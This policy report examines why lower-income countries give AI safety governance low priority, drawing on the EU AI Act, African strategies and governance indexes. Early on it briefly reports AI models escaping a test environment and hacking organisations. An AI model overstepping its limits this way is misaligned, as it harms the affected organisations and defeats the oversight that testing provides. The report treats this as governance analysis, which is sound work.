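# Government capacity constraints and the deprioritisation of AI safety in lower-income countries

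## What AI safety governance requires of a state

AI safety governance is the set of laws, institutions and routines by which a state identifies, tests for, prevents and responds to harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The work ranges from ordinary administration, such as keeping a list of the automated systems that a welfare ministry uses, to highly specialised tasks, such as checking whether a new model can break into computer networks. Many governments in poorer countries have published national AI strategies that promise growth and better public services, but far fewer have an office that could do either kind of work. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), who were civil servants in Bangladesh before they moved to the University of Melbourne, argue that Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia are writing rules for institutions that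 do not yet exist.

### Terms

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person and revises the list each July. This report uses "lower-income countries" to mean the bottom two groups, low-income and lower-middle-income. Rwanda is low-income. Ghana and Bangladesh, where income per person is roughly US$2,800, are lower-middle-income. Indonesia is now upper-middle-income, so it serves only as a comparison.

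State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through staff, money, information and legal authority. Bangladesh's national AI policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. But Chowdhury and Das report that the country's major government databases cannot exchange data. An official would struggle to trace how one ministry's automated decision used another ministry's records.

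Administrative bandwidth, a narrower idea, is the number of policy tasks that a government's qualified officials and leaders can handle at once. A state may employ hundreds of thousands of people and still have very few who can read a technical evaluation of an AI model. Chowdhury and Das expect Bangladesh's proposed National Data Governance Authority to open with about a dozen officials on loan from the information technology division, most with no background in machine learning. With so few staff, drafting a data-sharing rule would leave nobody to audit a credit-scoring system.

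Deployment risks are harms that come from how people and institutions use AI in a particular place. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives the example of credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of finance. Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy.

Frontier risks arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models, or from who controls them. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a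 new team*.

### The seven tasks

Governing AI for safety involves seven tasks. They follow a rough order, since a regulator cannot test a system it does not know about, but in practice a government has to carry out all of them at once.

| Task | Skills | Data | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out where AI is used | Procurement auditing; enough technical knowledge to spot AI inside a purchased product | Public contracts; registers of systems in use | A duty on agencies and firms to disclose |
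| Write rules | Legal drafting; knowledge of sectors such as banking and health | Evidence of local harm; a map of existing law | Authority to legislate or issue binding regulations |
| Create and staff a regulator | Public management; specialist recruitment | Estimates of workload and market pay | A founding statute, a budget line and independence from ministers |
| Test systems | Machine learning, statistics and security; local languages | Access to the system; test questions and outcome records from local use | A right to demand access and documents |
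| Receive complaints and incident reports | Case handling; technical investigation | Incident records in a common format | A duty to report; protection for whistleblowers |
| Enforce | Litigation; gathering evidence | Proof that will stand up in court; company accounts | Fines, withdrawal orders and some reach over foreign firms |
| Take part in international talks | Diplomacy with technical advice | Evidence from the country's own experience | A mandate to negotiate and to share confidential findings |

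A government can easily skip finding out where AI is used, because the task looks clerical. The European Union (EU) will get part of its inventory from information collected for another purpose. From December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system, and must send the results to the regulator, as Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A government without such a requirement has to rely mostly on its own purchasing records, which will not show what a private bank has bought.

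Writing rules for AI involves setting technical standards as well as passing a statute. A law can require a system to be accurate, but someone then has to define accuracy for a diagnostic tool or a hiring program and specify how a company proves it. Chowdhury and Das note that Europe's standards bodies missed their own deadline for this work.

Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires national authorities to be independent and impartial, and to have adequate infrastructure and technical, financial and human resources. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how member states apply the Act, Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. Both arrangements spare the government the cost of a new agency, but the existing bodies still need staff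 who understand AI systems.

Testing varies enormously in difficulty. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel which found machine translation turning antibiotics into insecticides. A nurse who speaks the language could catch that error with a list of common prescriptions and an afternoon. Checking whether a model can deceive its evaluators or help someone build a weapon takes rare specialists, and even Europe has few independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

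Complaints and incident reports help regulators find problems that their tests missed. McNeil reports that the European Commission has opened separate confidential channels for technology workers and users. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study of 24 countries, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, although most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation.

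Enforcement depends on the wording of the law as much as on staff. It was unclear whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a *New York Times* analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

International talks come last in the list partly because they depend on the other items. A delegation without test results or incident records from its own country can object to a standard but has little basis for proposing a better one. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan (lower-middle-income) complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. Orembo, who reports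 both remarks, concludes that African countries need institutions that can produce their own safety evidence.

### The EU AI Act as a measure of scale

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the fullest attempt so far to perform all seven tasks under one law. All 27 member states are high-income countries with decades of experience in product regulation, so their difficulties give some idea of how demanding the work is. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), national authorities oversee AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants. The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole charge of general-purpose models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT.

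Chowdhury and Das put the AI Office at around 140 staff, which was right when they wrote. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan counted 36 people in the unit in late July 2026. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more people for the office, which would bring it to about 180 if all of them are additional to the earlier total. It is not clear how many of the 38 will work on safety. The *New York Times* analysis from late September still put the safety unit at only about 40.

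Money is only part of the difficulty. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, and low pay, slow hiring and pressure to balance nationalities have held back recruitment, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, Lawfare reports. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit.

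The office has nonetheless begun to act. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and include demanding documents, evaluating models and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, one set on safety and security and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A few dozen specialists can evidently start supervising the world's largest AI companies if they have a strong law and a large market behind them.

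Chowdhury and Das misstate the other widely circulated figure when they write that only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. Eight is the number of national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, as Marcelin records. In early September 2025 the official list had seven, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025), and so many governments were late that the board of member-state representatives postponed its September meeting until October.

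Progress since then has been slow, and most member states were still late fifteen months after the deadline. By the Future of Life Institute's count of 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, nine states had designated both of the authorities that the Act requires, twelve had partly done so and six had designated none. The most recent figures are from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report published in November. By then, 16 states had not made a final decision, of which ten had made a provisional choice and six had made none. The newspaper lists Hungary among those six, but the institute lists it as having designated both authorities.

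The EU has also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the rules were due to apply. The Commission had originally tied the delay to a question of capacity, whether technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready. The *New York Times* analysis also attributes the slow implementation to fears about competitiveness, which are a matter of priorities.

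These figures apply only partly to Bangladesh or Rwanda. The AI Office serves an entire continental market, supervises companies across the world and also promotes European AI, so its figure of 140 should not be read as the minimum for a national regulator. The designation figures are more relevant, because naming an authority is about the least demanding step in the sequence, and most of these wealthy governments had not completed it on time.

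### Countries that build frontier models and countries that use them

The companies that build frontier models are based in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China. If the governments of these countries pass the necessary laws, they can inspect a model before release, question the engineers and stop a launch. Nearly every other country, including every lower-income one, imports these models, whether through a phone app, a subscription or a product that a local bank has bought from a foreign vendor.

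The EU sits between the two. It builds a few advanced models, but most of those it supervises come from abroad, and it can influence their developers because it can shut them out of a rich market. A government with a small, poor market has much less leverage. Orembo points out that safety institutes elsewhere, the public bodies that test advanced models, depend on voluntary arrangements with developers. Few countries of the Global South belong to the institutes' network, though Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, does. Models published for download are easier to test, since any government with enough computing power and a few engineers can do so without permission.

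A country that only uses frontier models largely does not have to test the raw capabilities of closed models before release or supervise security inside the companies that make them, though the dangers behind that work may still matter to it. Everything else on the list remains, but the regulator deals with the bank, hospital or ministry that deploys the system, which local courts can reach even when they cannot reach the developer. Testing shifts towards local languages and local records, because a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still fail in a setting that its developers never tried. Officials also need to be able to read a foreign evaluation and judge how much of it applies at home.

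National authorities in the EU already do roughly this share of the work. The regulator in Cyprus enforces rules on the use of AI systems, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. A lower-income country has the same national workload but fewer specialists, and no equivalent of the Commission to supervise general-purpose models for it.

### Capacity or choice

Chowdhury and Das insist that the gap between rich and poor countries in carrying out AI regulation is structural and has nothing to do with political will. Estonia's experience makes that hard to accept as a complete explanation. The European Commission has criticised Estonia, a high-income country known for its digital public services, for its delay in setting up oversight. According to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*, its minister for justice and digital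 affairs, Liisa Pakosta, attributed part of the delay to the EU's own changes to the law, said the decisions could wait for the next parliament, and argued that a central EU authority would do the job better. Estonia is small, and its officials may well be overstretched, but its government would also prefer the EU to do this work.

In lower-income countries, it is even harder to tell how much of AI safety's low priority comes from a lack of capacity and how much from choice. A government with a dozen qualified officials is severely short of staff, but it still chooses whether they spend the year courting data-centre investors or setting up a complaints desk. If capacity is the main obstacle, money, training and shared institutions should move safety up the agenda. But if governments have weighed AI safety against electricity, jobs and schools and ranked it lower, the same help may only free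 up resources for what they already wanted to do.

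## How official documents and indexes rank AI safety

Strategies and speeches are the most accessible evidence of a government's priorities. A minister can mention the dangers of AI without a laboratory or an inspectorate, so a shortage of staff is a weaker excuse for not mentioning them than for not having a regulator. But promises also take little effort, and a government may write at length about risks that it never acts to manage.

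### Strategies and speeches in Africa

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026, along with AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the AU. (The introduction mentions twelve countries, but the methods section and table list thirteen.) All thirteen are lower-income except South Africa, which is upper-middle-income. Uganda, which appears only among the speeches and statements, is also lower-income.

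The authors read every document in full and rated it by judgement, because the set was too small and varied for statistical text analysis. For each strategy, they recorded its tone, how much it emphasised development, how prominent safety and risk were, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the governments' speeches into three postures. "Development Champions" present AI mainly as an engine of growth, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" do a fair amount of both.

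All thirteen strategies scored high on development. For example, Nigeria links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. On safety, six strategies scored Low, six scored Med-High or High, and South Africa's scored Medium.

| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
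| Kenya | Med-High | Med-High |
| African Union | Med-High | Med-High |
| Ghana | Med-High | Medium |
| Rwanda | Med-High | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Med-High | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Med-High |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not rated |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low |

Nine countries appear in both the strategy and speech sets. Four of them scored lower on safety in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. Leaders seem to emphasise safety somewhat less when they address an audience, although the occasion may explain part of the difference.

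When the documents discuss risk, they mostly cover disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy is the most methodical, with a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks. Concentrated power, democratic erosion, dependence on foreign technology and the dangers of more capable models receive little attention. Iluobe and Selvan argue that the familiar harms get more attention because they have identifiable victims, fit the rules that governments already have, and sometimes hurt politicians personally. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for instance, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions.

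They call the familiar harms "proximate" and the others "structural". The terms correspond roughly to deployment risks and frontier risks, but the distinction depends on how soon a harm arrives and how easily one country can deal with it, rather than where it comes from. Cybercrime is proximate, although an attack that only the most advanced models could carry out is a frontier risk. Technological dependence is structural, although a ministry can become dependent on a foreign supplier for ordinary software. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would be hard to classify because it came from frontier capabilities and had already happened.

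These choices affect the result. Kenya's strategy discusses "platform power" and "data colonialism", and the essay cites both when describing attention to proximate risks. Both could just as well count as worries about concentrated power, which would make structural risks less absent than the essay suggests. The essay is also inconsistent about how absent they are, since they receive "little attention" in its findings and apparently none in its conclusion.

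### How far to trust the ratings

The study is a useful first reading, but its ratings are fairly uncertain. It defines what it looked for but gives no cut-off between ratings such as Medium and Med-High, and it reports no check on whether two readers would rate the same document alike. The 35 speeches and statements come from eleven bodies, about three each, so one unusual speech could change a country's label. Language and translation problems also kept some material out.

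Ethiopia's safety rating depends on which documents are scored. Its strategy scored Med-High, level with Kenya's and above South Africa's, but its speeches scored Low. The essay opens with Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's remark, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Its discussion of results groups Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries focused much more heavily on adoption. This reasonably describes Ethiopia's speeches but does not fit the essay's own rating of its strategy.

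The uniform score for development is probably less informative than it appears. Governments commission AI strategies largely to promote AI, so a strategy that neglected growth would be unusual. Because the score does not vary, it also cannot help explain why Morocco scored High on safety and Senegal Low.

Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that they studied the continent's most engaged governments, since most African states have no AI strategy. They infer that the picture across the continent is probably worse. That seems likely for written policy, but it is still a guess about countries they did not examine. Their general claim that African governments pay comparatively little attention to safety also needs qualifying, because half of the strategies they rated, counting the AU's, scored Med-High or better for safety. A firmer finding is that development scored High in every strategy and every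 set of speeches except Morocco's, which scored Medium, while safety ranged from Low to High.

### What the international indexes measure

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, is the broadest assessment, covering 135 countries and territories. Local researchers answered up to 382 questions using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The index has five equally weighted dimensions, one of which is "Trust and Safety". Within each dimension, government policy on AI makes up 60% of the score, civil society activity 10%, and background conditions 30%. The data on background conditions come from other organisations.

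Trust and Safety is Africa's highest-scoring dimension, averaging 26 out of 100 against 23 for labour and skills. This does not necessarily show that African governments are attending to AI safety, because the score also reflects background conditions, including general cybersecurity, data protection, consumer protection and peacefulness. Tunisia, a lower-middle-income country, scored zero for AI policy across the whole index but still received 24 for Trust and Safety.

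The country scores offer a rough test of Iluobe and Selvan's ratings. Nigeria and Morocco, whose strategies they rated High, also score well on Trust and Safety, with 63 and 52. Below that level, the scores do not follow the ratings. The four Med-High countries average 34, slightly less than the 36 averaged by the five Low countries that the index covers. Egypt, which they rated Low, scored 48, while Rwanda, at Med-High, scored 31. This does not prove the ratings wrong, because the two exercises measure different things, but it is a good reason not to rely much on any one country's rating.

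The index also records harmful uses of AI by governments themselves, which governments are unlikely to disclose in their strategies. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had deployed systems posing unacceptable risks, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The countries include Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Pakistan and Uganda, all lower-income, as well as the United States, France and Germany. The penalty is small, at most 10% of a country's final score, and does not affect the Trust and Safety score, so Pakistan scores 61 for Trust and Safety, two points more than the United States, despite a documented case. Countries with a free press and active campaigners may also look worse because people there can report the abuse.

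Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh made a narrower assessment of how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from the most capable models, for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's law requires AI incidents to be reported, and used the answers to rate each country from S (the highest tier) to D on 22 indicators. The top two tiers mean relatively stable arrangements. About half of the ratings for institutions and organisation reached those tiers, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation and 27% for accountability.

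Only three of the 24 countries are lower-income: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Overall, they were about as ready as the eight upper-middle-income countries, and both groups were well behind the thirteen high-income ones. The three were particularly weak in technical evaluation, which a shortage of specialists would help to explain. But three countries are too few to establish a pattern, especially as one is India, whose size and technology industry make it a poor guide to Benin or Nepal. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against extending the results to other countries. Their assessment also doesn't measure enthusiasm for adoption, so it can show that safety arrangements are weak but not that a government ranks them below growth.

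The AGILE Index (AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index) compares AI governance across countries at different income levels and stages of technological development. Its 2025 edition covers 40 countries, up from 14 in 2024. It shares some researchers with the World Internet Conference assessment, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. According to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), high-income countries tend to have stronger regulatory structures and technical capacity, while many middle-income countries show awareness and intent but struggle with enforcement and coordination. This pattern is consistent with a shortage of capacity, but the middle-income group includes Brazil and China as well as Kenya, so it does not isolate the lower-income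 countries.

Indexes can rate the same country very differently. The Philippines, which the World Bank classed as lower-middle-income at the time, scored 85 for policy capacity and 71 for governance in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, but only 48 for AI infrastructure, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025). That index measures how well a government can bring AI into public services. In the index by Adams and colleagues, which gives more weight to binding rules and evidence of action, the Philippines scored 37 for Trust and Safety and 25 for AI policy. An official in Manila could therefore present the country's AI governance as strong or weak, depending on which index they cited.

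### Whether richer countries also put adoption first

If rich and poor governments both put AI adoption ahead of safety, poverty is not the reason. To support a capacity explanation, a study would have to find that poorer governments give safety lower priority than richer ones do, and preferably that the gap is wider for more expensive safety work. Iluobe and Selvan cannot show this because they have no comparison group outside Africa, but they accept that African governments are not unique in favouring adoption.

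Adams and colleagues come closer, recording for each topic whether a country had adopted a framework, such as a law, strategy or guideline, and whether its government had taken any practical initiative. AI literacy (teaching people to understand and use AI) is a reasonable if imperfect stand-in for AI adoption. "Safety and security" covers matters such as system reliability and protection against misuse. The table gives the share of countries in each region with a framework or an initiative.

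| Region | Literacy framework | Safety framework | Literacy initiative | Safety initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (32 countries) | 78% | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| Asia and Oceania (30) | 63% | 53% | 70% | 43% |
| South and Central America (14) | 50% | 57% | 71% | 7% |
| Africa (39) | 36% | 21% | 54% | 21% |

In all four regions, more governments have acted on literacy than on safety, though the gap in Europe is only nine percentage points. Europe's lead in written frameworks also owes much to the EU's AI Act. Of the ten European countries that have gained a safety framework since the index's first edition in 2024, nine did so through the Act, which is little evidence that each decided separately to put safety first.

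Other evidence from rich countries also shows that a preference for adoption is not limited to poor ones. US federal policy has shifted towards deregulation, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because of fears about competitiveness.

Africa lags much further behind Europe on AI safety than on AI literacy. All but a handful of the 39 African countries counted are lower-income. The share of African governments with a literacy initiative is nearly three-quarters of the European figure, but for safety it is less than a third. Limited capacity would roughly explain this gap, since a ministry can run a training course with a few teachers but needs specialists to test an AI system. However, African governments also write about safety less often than about literacy, which a lack of engineers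 explains less well. Either drafting staff are scarce too, or officials already give safety a lower priority when they decide what to write about.

Latin America does not show a simple link between income and attention to AI safety. Most of the fourteen countries in the regional group are upper-middle-income or high-income, and more of them have a framework for safety than for literacy. Yet only one has a practical initiative on safety and security, a much lower share than in Africa. Peru (upper-middle-income) has the widest set of binding AI rules of any country in the index's Global South group, covering thirteen topics. Bolivia, which is lower-middle-income, scored 3 out of 100 for AI policy, compared with 48 for Peru and 69 for Brazil (also upper-middle-income). These scores are consistent with an explanation based on income, but Bolivia is a single case.

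Trust and Safety scores vary widely among Asia's lower-income countries. Pakistan scored 61, India 57, Bangladesh 33 and Cambodia 22. The Kyrgyz Republic, also lower-middle-income, adopted a Digital Code in 2025 that requires risk assessments for AI systems and lets people take objections to automated decisions to a regulator or court. The country's overall score of 52 is higher than those of New Zealand and Singapore, both high-income. This suggests that a government short of money can still make AI protections prominent in its laws, though a high score for a recent code may reflect its text more than its effects.

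This research barely covers the Pacific islands. Australia and New Zealand are the only countries from Oceania in the index, and the World Internet Conference assessment includes only Australia. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, places Pacific and Caribbean island states in a group that works mainly through regional and international bodies and often borrows regulatory templates from them. Cai and Guan classify most AU members as "development-first", and describe Southeast Asian countries as balancing development against outside rules and India and Brazil as seeking more control over technology and regulation. But they treat capability as the main explanation from the start, so we can't use their groups to determine whether capability or preference matters more.

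Research on the most advanced models has the same gap in coverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes only three lower-income countries, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The research team chose the sample partly for the languages its members could read.

The two forewords to the report by Adams and colleagues disagree about why developing countries score low. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme attributes this to conditions such as infrastructure, finance and institutional capacity, and cautions against reading the scores as a lack of ambition. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that these governments lack bargaining power, not simply capacity, because they must regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot replace. He also admits that funders like himself have preferred literacy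 campaigns to oversight bodies, partly because the campaigns are easier to measure and less contested. If he is right, some of the gap between literacy and safety reflects donors' priorities.

The regional figures therefore give the capacity explanation some support, mainly because Africa's gap is much wider for safety than for literacy. But they are far from a proper test, because countries in the same region can have very different incomes, such as Norway and Ukraine in Europe or Japan and Afghanistan in Asia. A better test would compare the same safety and adoption measures by income group, leaving out background conditions and counting the AI Act once.

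### Rules that do not mention AI

Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, raises a more basic objection to looking for regulation in AI strategies. Sidney argues that African states already regulate AI through laws that are not labelled as AI laws. Data protection acts limit what information developers may use and restrict fully automated decisions. Procurement rules determine which suppliers can sell to the state, and cybersecurity law affects how they build and run their systems. On this view, Africa is ahead of many richer jurisdictions in several respects.

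The objection is valid, because both methods can miss protections in general laws. Iluobe and Selvan read strategies and speeches, so an old data protection act would not affect their ratings. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chose to count only rules that address AI, leaving out general cybersecurity and data protection rules. Ethiopian leaders' speeches, for example, scored Low on safety, yet the country's 2024 data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

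Adams and colleagues accepted laws of this kind as evidence, and their figures partly support Sidney's view. Fifteen of the 39 African countries have a framework on human oversight of AI and thirteen have one on redress, compared with eight on safety and security. Human oversight is the most widely covered topic on the continent, slightly ahead of AI literacy. If the right to challenge a machine's decision counts as part of safety, African governments neglect safety less than their speeches suggest.

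In practice, only five African countries had a government initiative on human oversight, and only five had one on redress. Four had a framework for buying AI, but none had an initiative on it. General purchasing rules may cover some AI purchases without being noticed, but Sidney does not show that they do.

Sidney concedes much of this, arguing that African rules are often well designed but lack the power to bind, which the essay calls "governance without power". A regulator needs something a supplier cannot ignore, such as access to a large market, a big government contract or a credible threat of penalties. Uganda, Kenya and Malawi were early to assert control over data and automated decisions, but they lack the leverage of a large market.

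The objection therefore counts against the claim that African governments leave AI unregulated. Iluobe and Selvan tried to show something weaker, and the objection does not overturn their finding about emphasis. A parliament that passed a privacy law to deal with banks and telephone companies may have protected people from some uses of AI without deciding how much AI safety mattered. The older laws also mostly address deployment risks. A data protection authority can question a lender about an automated refusal, but it has no obvious way under its law to find out whether a freely downloadable model could help someone break into the national payments system.

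## From a written policy to a working regulator

Governments usually follow similar steps to turn a policy into a working regulator. Officials draft the policy and the cabinet approves it. Parliament passes a statute conferring powers that a policy cannot give, such as the right to demand documents or impose a fine. The government then creates a body, appoints its head, hires and trains staff, and writes procedures for inspecting a system or handling a complaint. The body can take its first enforcement action only after these steps are complete.

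The order can vary. A ministry can open an office by administrative decision rather than statute, although it can normally only advise and coordinate. The early steps are also much cheaper than the later ones. A few good writers can produce a policy in months, but an inspectorate needs engineers and lawyers for as long as it exists.

| Country | Furthest step on record | Still missing | Latest evidence |
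|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (low-income) | Cabinet approved an agency; the president appointed three senior officers | AI statute, inspection procedures, enforcement | October 2026 |
| Ghana (lower-middle) | President launched a strategy that Cabinet had approved | Responsible AI Authority | July 2026 |
| Kenya (lower-middle) | Strategy launched; Cabinet committee formed; policy in draft and bill in the Senate | AI risk and safety institute | July 2026 |
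| Zimbabwe (lower-middle) | Strategy launched | Every body it proposes | May 2026 |
| Bangladesh (lower-middle) | Policy text released | Seven proposed bodies | April 2026 |
| Indonesia (upper-middle, for comparison) | Strategy launched in 2020 | Ethics council | April 2026 |
| South Africa (upper-middle, for comparison) | Draft published, then withdrawn | An approved policy | April 2026 |

None of the new AI bodies in the table has a recorded enforcement action.

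### Drafts, approvals and statutes

Published dates for Ghana's AI strategy differ by up to three and a half years. Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, which studies internet policy in Africa, gives October 2022. Chowdhury and Das describe a launch in October 2023 and Cabinet approval in February 2026. News Ghana's *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24* (2026) still gave the plan's period as 2023 to 2033.

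Ghana's communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, referred to "the strategy that we launched today" at a ceremony in Accra on 24 April 2026, according to MyJoyOnline's *AI is a pathway to advancing national development*. This is the best evidence of when Ghana launched its AI strategy, which runs from 2025 to 2035. The dates in 2022 and 2023 most likely belong to earlier versions, which would mean that Ghana took about three years to turn a written plan into an official one.

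*The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022), the ministry's own text, is dated April 2022, but Cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*. This explains why the Government of Rwanda (2026) told the International Labour Conference that it had adopted the policy in 2022, while most commentators say 2023. The approval date is better for measuring progress because the policy's timetable starts in the financial year 2023/24. Kimumwe's date of 2019 fits neither document.

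Statutes can take much longer. Rwanda's general law on information and communication technology (ICT) took eight years, from a proposal in 2008 to approval in 2016, according to The New Times' *Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework*. Officials blamed long consultations and say a task force will speed up the law's revision to cover AI. Rwanda still had no dedicated AI statute in July 2026, according to the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report*, a survey by CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

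The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) put a national policy and light regulation first, with an AI act to follow as the technology matured. But a senator's bill reached the Senate in February 2026, while the ministry was still writing the policy. CIPIT reports that this started an argument about whether the policy or the law should come first. A law written before the policy may give powers to a body that the policy does not include.

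South Africa withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026, after publishing it in the official gazette, because it contained fake academic and legal references generated by an AI system. iAfrica (2026) describes this in its summary of a report by France's development finance agency and the Lawyers Hub, a digital law organisation in Nairobi.

The episode shows that officials cleared a national policy for publication without checking its references. Anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a journal article exists, so this was a failure of ordinary review. It is weak evidence that South Africa lacks people who understand AI, since its universities have some of the continent's strongest research groups. Richer governments have had the same problem. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a report that contained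 invented references.

Overworked drafters may have used a chatbot in place of research assistants, which would make this partly a capacity problem. But a well-staffed office can take the same shortcut. The government also showed some capacity to correct mistakes by withdrawing the text while it was still a draft.

### Bodies that exist on paper

Ghana's strategy provides for a Responsible AI Authority within the first year of implementation, according to iAfrica's *Ghana Launches First National AI Strategy*. News reports before the launch called it the Responsible AI Office, as did Chowdhury and Das, who noted five days after the launch that it did not yet exist. If the year runs from the launch, Ghana has until April 2027 to set it up.

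The authority may not regulate anything. Its models are Singapore's National AI Office, Egypt's National AI Council and the United Kingdom's Office for AI. Those governments set up the offices mainly to coordinate policy, and Britain absorbed its office into a ministry in 2024. If Ghana follows these examples closely, it will still need another agency to inspect systems and fine companies.

Each Ghanaian ministry has named an AI "focal person". George said that these officials would drive the use of AI in the public service, so the first people in post have the job of promoting adoption. In July 2026 the ministry also promised a ten-year delivery framework with annual milestones. Business & Financial Times' *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026) presented the framework as an answer to doubts about implementation. Milestones would make delay easier to spot, but a second plan does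 not itself set up an office to regulate AI.

Ghana's earlier technology policies had mixed results. According to MyJoyOnline's *Ghana's new AI strategy*, a communications policy from the 1990s achieved nothing, but a national conference in 2001 led to the National Information Technology Agency, which coordinates the government's computer systems.

Kenya's strategy lists a plan to "develop a national AI risk and safety institute" among its flagship projects. The indicator for that group of projects is the number of ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted, so Kenya could report success without opening the institute. The strategy also calls for two AI task forces inside a data governance office and a cybersecurity centre that were only proposals at the time.

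CIPIT's account of Kenya's institutions in July 2026 does not include a safety institute. Instead, the draft national policy proposes a National AI and Emerging Technologies Council, and the Senate bill would create an Office of the AI Commissioner. Parliament and the ministry may eventually merge these ideas, but Kenya now has three proposed bodies with no settled division of work.

A country without an AI regulator may still have other agencies doing some of a regulator's work. In Kenya, for example, the Communications Authority has a sandbox (a supervised trial scheme) for AI products, and the national standards bureau has published a draft code of practice. Neither gives citizens much help against a harmful system already in use.

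Indonesia has had the longest to act. Its 2020 strategy called for an ethics council, but Chowdhury and Das reported that the council still did not exist in April 2026. In 2024, hackers breached the National Data Centre while the authorities were introducing facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework. Indonesia is richer than the lower-income countries in the table and has a large civil service, so poverty alone is unlikely to explain a delay of more than five years.

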